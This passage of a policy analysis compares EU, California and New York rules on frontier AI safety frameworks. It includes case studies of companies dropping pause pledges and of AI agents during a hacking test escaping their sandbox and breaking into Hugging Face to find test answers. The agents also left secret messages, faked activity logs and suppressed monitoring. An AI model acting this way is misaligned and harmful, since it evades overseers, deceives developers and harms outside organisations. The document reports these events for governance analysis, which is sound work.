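*Article 91* of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may request access to the model, including its source code. California's SB 53 gives state officials no comparable power.

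Article 93 of the AI Act then allows the Commission to request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright, but it oddly omits Article 55, which covers systemic risk. The Commission can request mitigation of systemic risks where its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It might therefore fine a company whose only failing is a poor process for assessing risk before ordering it to improve that process.

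Article 93 also lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". If, during talks with the AI Office, a provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding on that provider.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. Fines apply to providers that intentionally or negligently break the Act, give misleading information, refuse access to a model or ignore a requested measure. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

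Coglianese and Lazer calculate that a 10 per cent chance of a €600 million fine has an expected cost of €60 million, which would outweigh a €50 million cost of holding a model back. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small to do so. Actual EU fines could be much lower, since they must be proportionate and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel them. Product liability law separately covers compensation for people harmed by a model.

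To penalise a signatory for departing from its framework, the Commission would have to find a breach of the Act, and the departure would be evidence of one. The Commission must also take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. Under SB 53, by contrast, failing to comply with a framework is itself a violation.

Whether the Commission can use these powers well depends on its staff and advisers. It has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. It sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

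Some supporters of the Act doubt that this is enough. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers argued that the most demanding obligations still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the ones about computing power and test results. If nobody can check whether an unredacted report is accurate, it is no more useful than a public summary.

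### Signing, refusing and leaving

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the *Safety and Security* chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, as the law firm UGGC Avocats noted in *AI Act*.

Refusing to sign the Code does not exempt Meta from Article 55. A provider that hasn't signed must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of complying. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider has to report its measures to the AI Office and is expected to explain how they satisfy the law, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office knows less about how it works. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code.

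The Code serves as a benchmark even for companies that rejected it. A non-signatory can depart from a measure, but it will probably have to explain why its own method is as good. Companies therefore have a reason to sign even if they disagree with the text. Signatories may withdraw at any time, after which they would be in the same position as Meta, which did not sign.

### How much of the American model Europe shares

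Under both the EU's Code and California's SB 53, the company studies its own models, decides which capabilities are dangerous, chooses most of its safeguards and records the results in a framework. One document can meet much of what both require. In November 2025, METR published an example framework that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. METR warned that the example might not fully comply with either and did not believe it would reduce risks to acceptable levels, so a framework can follow the headings of both texts and still be inadequate.

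SB 53 makes the framework the main legal obligation and relies heavily on publication to expose weak ones, whereas EU law requires companies to control the risk. A framework is one accepted way to do that, and a supervisor with the power to test models can judge whether it is adequate. The duty to publish and follow a framework therefore describes SB 53 well but only one part of the European system. The two would differ much less in practice if the Commission never challenged a company's idea of acceptable risk.

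The Commission has also begun to spell out what the Code's general phrases require. Its report *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, covers one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The Code distinguishes between the executives who own a risk, others who monitor it, a board-level body that oversees the process and a further group that checks whether the process works. The report compares these roles with practice in other safety-critical industries and turns them into a detailed checklist. A company that ignored the recommendations would find it harder to defend an unusual arrangement, although they do not amend the Code.

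The Code is also provisional under European law. The AI Office plans to review it at least every two years, though signatories would have to sign any new version. Under Article 55, providers may rely on a code only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. Complying with that standard would create a legal presumption that the provider meets the duties it covers, which is more protection than the Code offers. The standard could set firmer limits on acceptable risk or, like the Code, rely on each company's own criteria.

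## New York's RAISE Act and how it came to match California's law

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 12 June 2025, more than three months before California enacted SB 53. The bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it. On 27 March 2026 she signed the rewritten version, which takes most of its wording from SB 53 and drops that ban. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

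### The bill the legislature passed

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that both houses passed in June, would have required a developer to write, publish and implement a "safety and security protocol" before releasing a frontier model. This was a safety framework under another name, but it had to meet a minimum standard that SB 53 does not set. It had to describe reasonable protections that, if carried out, would "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm".

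Whatever its protocol contained, the developer also had to put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it could not deploy a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through a serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. "Deploy" included the company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as training and evaluation, so a company could not have avoided the ban by keeping a dangerous model for its staff.

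Developers would have judged the risk of a release themselves, without needing official approval, and the Attorney General could then have asked a court to penalise them or stop the release. The prohibition worked more like a negligence rule, because it depended on whether the risk was reasonable, although Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* lists it under strict liability. The bill also limited a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its model. Harm from a terrorist's misuse, for example, counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was reasonably foreseeable and better design or security could reasonably have prevented it.

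The bill did not define "unreasonable". Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this gave the Attorney General "extraordinary discretion". IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor’s desk* reported that the Senate vote was nearly unanimous, which suggests that few state senators shared that worry. The Senate sponsor, Gounardes (2025), compared the bill's safeguards to the seatbelts and airbags in a car.

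### How the text changed

New York's legislature customarily sends a bill to the governor only when the governor asks for it, as MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. Hochul received the RAISE Act on 9 December 2025, according to Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). California had enacted SB 53 ten weeks earlier.

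Hochul could also negotiate "chapter amendments", in which the governor signs the original bill and the legislature then passes a second one with the agreed changes. She has used them more than any of her predecessors, on about one bill in seven. Her opening proposal was "nearly verbatim" SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, thought it was far too weak, and the talks seemed to stall before the two sides settled on California's text with some additions. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December. The legislature took up the rewrite on 6 January and finished work on it on 11 March, Mondaq reports.

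The amendment, as the New York State Senate printed it, repeals the entire original article and replaces it with a new one.

| Subject | Bill of June 2025 | Law of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on computing power for such models | Those with a frontier model and annual revenue above $500 million |
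| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations, at a cost above $100 million; also some smaller models derived from one | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage; adds models that evade control |
| Content of the framework | Reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | A detailed description of how the developer handles ten subjects |
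| Duty to follow it | "Implement" | "Implement" and "comply with" |
| Safeguards | Must prevent unreasonable risk | No required level |
| Release | Barred if the risk is unreasonable | No bar |
| Test records | Detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Published summary of risk assessments and results |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, but for fewer kinds of incident |
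| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A company found to have committed five violations would have faced up to $130 million in penalties under the June bill. The maximum is now $13 million, compared with $5 million in California. The June bill also let the Attorney General seek a court order against a violation, but the new section on violations provides only for civil penalties.

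Without the bar on unsafe releases, New York's law, like California's, lets a developer release a model it knows to be dangerous if the developer's own framework allows it.

Because of the revenue test, young companies that spend heavily and earn little no longer have the full set of duties. A start-up with $300 million in training costs and $50 million in revenue would have had every duty under the June bill. It now has only the lighter duties of a smaller frontier developer, as in California, and does not need a framework. Route Fifty reports that the June bill's test would also have reached developers in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower.

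The June bill also covered models made by distillation, which means using a large model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. Hochul's proposal to replace the entire text with California's explains the removal of this clause more simply than CSIS's account, which is that legislators realised other techniques might also produce small but powerful models. That would have been a reason to widen the clause.

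Some of California's wording made the law stronger. The casualty threshold fell, and developers must now publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use. The legislature had already required developers to implement their protocols, but California's text added an explicit duty to comply with their own frameworks and made failure to do so a separate ground for a penalty.

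### The reasons people gave

Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, quote the message and report that technology companies had lobbied her hard. Her complaint has some merit for a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but legislators could have defined the phrase or let a regulator define it. The rewritten version is more specific about what a framework must discuss but leaves open how safe a model must be.

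Her second reason, given in a press release quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), was that the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government failed to act. Lobbyists had similarly argued to her that uniform state laws would give the industry certainty. Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group for New York's technology companies, welcomed the signing because alignment with California reduced "patchwork policy".

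A company can obey two different laws at once if one is just stricter than the other. A developer that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours can easily meet California's 15-day deadline, and one that withholds an unreasonably dangerous model in New York breaks no rule in California. Uniformity saves companies from preparing different documents for each state, which is a good argument for common definitions and report formats but a weaker one for giving up New York's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

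The sponsors treated the outcome as a victory. Gounardes called the act the strongest law in the country. Bores said New York had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the ceiling that some in the industry claimed it was.

### What New York kept and added

New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents despite an effort to extend it to 15 days. The clock starts when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. But New York also adopted California's narrow list of critical safety incidents, so the shorter deadline applies to fewer events than the sponsors intended. The June bill, for example, would have covered a theft of model weights that hurt nobody, if the theft was evidence of increased risk.

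The RAISE Act requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject in their framework, whereas California's law requires them to describe how they "approach" it. Gluck suspects that the change of verb makes little practical difference. The words "in detail" could matter more, because they give the state a basis for rejecting a vague document.

The largest addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It receives the incident reports and the summaries on internal use, and it must report each year to the governor and legislative leaders from January 2028. It can also make rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this power with the much more limited authority of California's agency. The law firm notes that the department has nearly a decade of experience regulating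 cybersecurity. The large developers pay for the office, and the department sets each developer's share.

A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing authority, the office does not judge whether a model is safe. A company that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any fees it owes.

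| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the company's approach to ten subjects | Describes in detail how the company handles the same subjects | Must be state of the art and set risk tiers with safeguards |
| Publication | Framework, with limited redactions | Framework, with limited redactions | Full text to the AI Office; public summary only if necessary |
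| Compliance duty | In the statute | In the statute | Signatories undertake to comply; a departure is evidence of a breach of the Act |
| Power to stop a release | None | None on safety grounds | Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a company that refuses |
| Outside evaluation | Optional; large developers disclose its extent | Optional; large developers disclose its extent | Required, with exceptions |
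| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

According to CSIS, the EU exempts a company from outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if the company cannot find adequate experts.

### Did SB 53 cause the change?

The events in New York are unusually direct evidence for the "lock-in effect" that CSIS said SB 53 might have. Both houses of New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act's bar on release before SB 53 covered safety frameworks. Six months later, the governor proposed replacing it with California's text and gave uniformity as one reason.

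Other provisions fit this sequence less well. CSIS reports that an early version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluation and protected whistleblowers. Neither appears in the text that passed in June, so legislators must have dropped both before SB 53 became a template. California's final law protects whistleblowers, but New York left that part out when it borrowed the rest.

CSIS mainly explains the similarity of frontier AI laws by the overlap among the people who work on them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group for the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another group for the code and co-wrote California's expert report. The New York sponsors drew on the same material, and a New York State Senate release about their bill links to the California report. But that report came out five days after the bill passed, so the link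 shows a shared outlook, not a source for the text. The overlap can explain why both states thought of requiring a published safety plan, but not why New York replaced its own definitions with California's almost word for word.

Hochul's bargaining power explains more. The legislature had passed a bar on release, which was removed only when the bill reached Hochul, who could veto it. She might have insisted on removing the bar even without SB 53. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which contained a similar bar, in 2024, when no state had a lighter law to offer as a substitute. But Hochul's veto power doesn't explain her choice of replacement. SB 53 clearly mattered there, because it gave her a complete text that another large state had enacted and that the industry could accept.

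The federal threat to state AI laws is a weaker explanation for the match with California. President Trump signed an executive order against such laws about a week before Hochul signed the bill, and matching California might have made New York look less like a source of conflicting rules. But the legislature had passed the stricter bill in June, while Congress was debating a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and Hochul presented her signature as a response to federal inaction. A veto would also have been a safer way to avoid conflict with the federal government, since the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers even the amended law a possible "prime target" for a federal challenge.

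The drafting history therefore shows that New York copied California, but not that the bar would have survived without SB 53. The case for lock-in would be much stronger if amendments from Hochul's office in the summer of 2025, before SB 53 was final, kept the bar and her December proposal dropped it. It is also possible that without SB 53 as an acceptable substitute, Hochul would have vetoed the RAISE Act, leaving New York with neither the bar nor the framework.

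A first law creates lock-in only if it makes later departures harder, so copying alone is not enough. The argument for uniformity could have that effect, because each state that adopts California's text gives companies another reason to object when the next state doesn't. California's law shaped most of New York's text, but New York still departed from it on deadlines, penalties and rulemaking, and Illinois later went further by requiring outside audits.

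### How far the new office can go

The office may adopt rules to implement the law "as needed". It may also consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks or provide more information after an incident. It could probably use these powers to standardise release reports so that readers could compare companies' risk assessments, which SB 53 does not ensure.

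It's less clear whether the office could require frameworks to reach a minimum level of safety. Supporters of such a rule could point to the breadth of "as needed". A developer could answer that the statute requires only a description of its safeguards, and that the statute's additional requirements all concern information. The US Agriculture Department's *Salmonella* limits failed in court on a similar point. The RAISE Act also gives the office no specific power to inspect a developer or test a model, so the office would have trouble checking whether a company met a safety standard.

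Gounardes tried to settle the question on 15 May by introducing the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026). The bill would order the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year in light of new science and any incidents. It went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. The bill does not prove that the office lacks this power already, since Gounardes may only want to make sure that the office uses it.

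The bill would bring back the unreasonable-risk test but apply it to the framework instead of each release. Developers must already comply with their frameworks, so any minimum the office set would bind them in practice. The office could, for example, require every framework to state when the company will withhold a model. New York would then be building on the text it took from California to restore part of the bar it gave up.

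## How the duties worked in their first year

New York's law does not take effect until 2027, so the early evidence on duties to publish and follow a safety framework comes from California and the EU. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety promise, which California's SB 53 probably allowed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. The state later sued OpenAI, but press accounts of the suit mention older, more general laws, not SB 53.

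### Changing the promise first

Suppose a developer promises in its framework not to release any model that can give novices meaningful help with a biological weapon until the model's safeguards have passed a certain test. On 1 March the developer finds that a new model can give novices this kind of help. The model's safeguards then fail the test.

If the company releases the model on 10 March anyway, it has failed to comply with its framework, and California's Attorney General can seek a penalty. But the company could first amend the framework on 9 March to require only that it "consider" the test result. It could then release the same model, with the same weak safeguards, on 10 March without breaking the duty to comply, because it would be following the framework it had that day. It would have until 8 April to publish the new version and its reasons.

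Amendments to the framework become public, so a company that worries about its customers, staff or reputation may prefer to keep its promise. In Europe, a company that amended its framework would still have a separate duty under Article 55 to mitigate the risk.

A legislature could close most of this gap by letting amendments take effect only after publication, or by holding each model to the framework in force when its testing began. A ban on amendments that weaken a framework would be cruder, because it would give companies a reason to promise very little at the start and would prevent them from dropping safeguards that turned out to be useless.

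### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic made the most prominent revision of 2026 on 24 February, when it released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level required. Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time, but version 3.0 does not include that commitment.

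Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. The first was that tests had not produced clear answers. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to make a strong case.

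Anthropic also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation. Its third reason was that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that meeting the top standard for protecting model weights, designed to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible".

Competition is behind much of this. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, less responsible developers might take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Coglianese and Lazer described the same problem in 2003, showing why a firm might avoid a study that could require it to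 spend money.

Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had. It now publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that explains why it decided to go ahead with its models. The old policy required protection against theft by states at higher capability levels, and Anthropic now recommends this protection for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest account of its constraints to a promise it would not keep. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and they note that the company will largely judge its own progress.

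People disagree about how firm the old promise was. From its second version, the policy allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that Anthropic employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times.

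Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. The company addresses its duties under SB 53 through public documents that include a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Unless that framework contained the pledge or incorporated the policy, Anthropic could drop the pledge without amending anything SB 53 required it to follow. Even if the framework had contained the pledge, Anthropic could have removed it, and the explanation it published would probably have satisfied the rule on justifying changes.

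The two documents can also cover different risks. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary policy drops earlier references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes some cyberattacks, so Anthropic must still address them in the framework the law requires.

Other developers have also backed away from commitments to pause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, assesses nine leading companies in its AI Safety Index. Its latest index, from July 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. In earlier editions, a panel of outside experts gave each company letter grades after reviewing public documents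 and the company's survey answers.

The 2025 assessment of twelve frameworks used a more detailed method, scoring each text against 65 criteria derived from risk management in safety-critical industries. The median score was about 18 per cent. The assessment came out before SB 53 took effect, so repeating it on the 2026 frameworks would show whether the legal duty has made companies' promises more precise, but not whether companies keep them.

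### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A company accused of breaking its framework can also dispute what the framework means. OpenAI did this in February 2026, days after releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the release broke the framework and therefore SB 53. OpenAI disputes this (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework requires additional safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to prevent them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

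OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the additional safeguards only for models that combine high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report that accompanied the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

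Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. It also doubted the finding on autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has said it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on proxy tests.

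OpenAI was more cautious about the model's cyber abilities. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold but treated it as "High" anyway. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have had to apply the disputed safeguards even under its own reading of the framework. Its position therefore looks inconsistent, though a court could still find that the framework did not require the same caution on both questions.

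OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending the framework before the release. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the office sued, OpenAI's good faith might protect it from a charge of making misleading statements, but a court would have to decide whether good faith matters to the separate duty to comply with the framework.

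A similar complaint would be harder to make now that OpenAI's framework under SB 53 is the Frontier Governance Framework, which makes fewer specific commitments that a watchdog could accuse the company of breaking.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents built on two models, one unreleased, got out of the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible.

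OpenAI's published commitments covered this danger only in part. SB 53 requires a framework to address the risks of internal use, which arguably includes testing. But the required framework is about catastrophic risk, and the break-in did far less harm than the statute's definition requires. The Preparedness Framework has safeguards against models that deceive their developer, but OpenAI reads those safeguards narrowly. It is therefore hard to name a commitment that OpenAI clearly broke in this incident.

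The argument that reporting was mandatory was also weak. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two lawyers at LawAI, goes through the four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53. Three require actual injury, death or catastrophic damage, so they do not apply. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, and an incident must meet all three parts of that definition.

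| Part of the definition | Reason to think the incident met it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring | The agents bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers | They may simply have used every available means; early reports did not show whether they hid their efforts |
| This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking skill on a set task, and had not planned for an attack on a real company | The incident began during an evaluation of hacking |
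| It shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a real attack without instructions | Nobody was hurt and the financial harm was limited |

Arnold and Llerena considered the third part the hardest to satisfy. The evidence on the first part has become stronger since their July analysis. METR's independent investigation, published in late August, found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The faked logs are good evidence of deception, but they don't show whether the incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

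KQED's simpler explanation, that the law did not apply because it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, rests on too broad a reading of the exclusion. The statute excludes deception only in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and a hacking test is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer.

The state did not think a report was due. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all. Snow spoke before METR published its findings. His office later told Mission Local that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

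New York's shorter deadline would probably have made no difference, because its law and the Illinois law share California's definition. Arnold and Llerena also point out that the definition is circular. Officials often need more information to judge whether a model was deceptive or the risk increased. A report is supposed to supply it, but a company owes one only if those conditions are already met. Even then, the report need include little more than a date and a short summary.

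Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident. He has an interest in defending it, but its duties were broader than SB 53's. Newsom's office answered that SB 53 was designed for lawmakers to update as threats changed.

A later case may fit SB 53's definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If this happened in ordinary internal use, the exclusion for evaluations would not apply. The state would still have to decide whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders may not learn whether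 OpenAI filed one.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI said it would put stronger controls on its agents, test them in more isolated environments and spend significantly more on intervening quickly when a model misbehaves, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). It also reviewed other model activity, notified affected organisations and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

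In August OpenAI went further and asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI is rewriting its own safety rules because of the months of escapes that led up to the attack.

These are substantial changes, but the publish-and-follow duty does not seem to have caused them. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, the public was alarmed and OpenAI faced political pressure. SB 53 may have a larger effect from now on, because once OpenAI writes the new controls into the framework the law requires, it must follow them or publicly explain why it changed them.

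OpenAI also chose how much outsiders could examine. From 26 June to 13 July, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how effective its safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. One would need that information to judge whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

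### Investigations and penalties

In August, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the incident, and on 29 September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena shows that the state can demand answers under its general powers, but when Bonta sued on 16 November, his office said that OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about the extent of the problem, the L.A. Times reports.

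Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about its precautions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the legal claims as public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI responded that it has cooperated with Bonta's office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified.

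The choice of law fits the remedies Bonta wants. He has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky conduct, the Associated Press reports, which goes beyond the civil penalties that SB 53 provides. The older laws also let him challenge the quality of OpenAI's safeguards without showing that the company broke a promise in its framework. The framework could still help him as evidence of what OpenAI told the public. If he wins, the most important restriction on a frontier developer to come out of the incident will have little to do with the duty to publish and follow a framework.

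In Europe, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. One group of requests covered model security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. Such requests come before any formal proceedings.

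The EU's digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed in October that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who agreed that the rules do not apply during testing. But he said they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

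If the companies contest this, the courts may have to decide. The objection is weaker for one of the two OpenAI models because the company had already released it, though not in the form it was testing. The outcome matters well beyond this case because the Code's broader rules on reporting incidents help little if the law does not apply to models under test.

California and the EU do not appear to have penalised any developer so far for breaking these duties. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported on 15 October that the EU inquiry was still gathering evidence and had made no finding (*OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查*). No fine had come to light by early December. A few months is a short time for such cases, so the absence of penalties is weak evidence that companies have complied.

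The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than California's. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, the EU maximum of 3 per cent is $1.95 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would need to prove 1,950 violations, each with the maximum penalty, to match the EU fine. For a large company in California, bad publicity, lawsuits and the loss of customers probably matter more than the statutory penalty.

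### What older planning laws achieved

One year of AI regulation is too short to show whether planning duties reduce harm, but older laws of this type have a longer record. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied rules that 14 US states adopted to reduce toxic pollution. The states required manufacturing plants to examine how they used toxic chemicals and write plans for using or releasing less. In Massachusetts, for example, a plant had to prepare a plan but did not have to carry it out.

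Bennear used data on about 31,000 plants that report their chemical releases to the federal government. She compared changes in pollution at plants subject to planning rules with changes at plants in other states, so that a nationwide fall in pollution would not count as an effect of the rules. Plants subject to the rules cut their releases by about 30 per cent more and were more likely to change their production methods to create less waste. The effect lasted for about six years after a state adopted its rules and then faded.

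This is encouraging for SB 53, which goes further by requiring developers to comply with what they write. But a plant that studies its use of chemicals often finds it is wasting materials it has paid for, so it can cut pollution and save money. It may also make the cheapest changes first, which could explain why the effect faded. A frontier developer may find useful improvements too, but its most important safety measure could be to delay a profitable model. Bennear's results are weak evidence of whether a firm will follow its plan when that is expensive.

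Catastrophes are also much harder to count than pounds of chemicals. If each of ten developers had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, there would be one about every ten years on average. If planning duties cut that risk by 30 per cent, the average interval would rise to about 14 years, and nobody could detect the change from a few years of data. Researchers would have to count something more common, such as escapes from test environments or safeguards that failed without causing injury, but California's reporting rules leave out most of those events.

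## Required outside audits and evaluations

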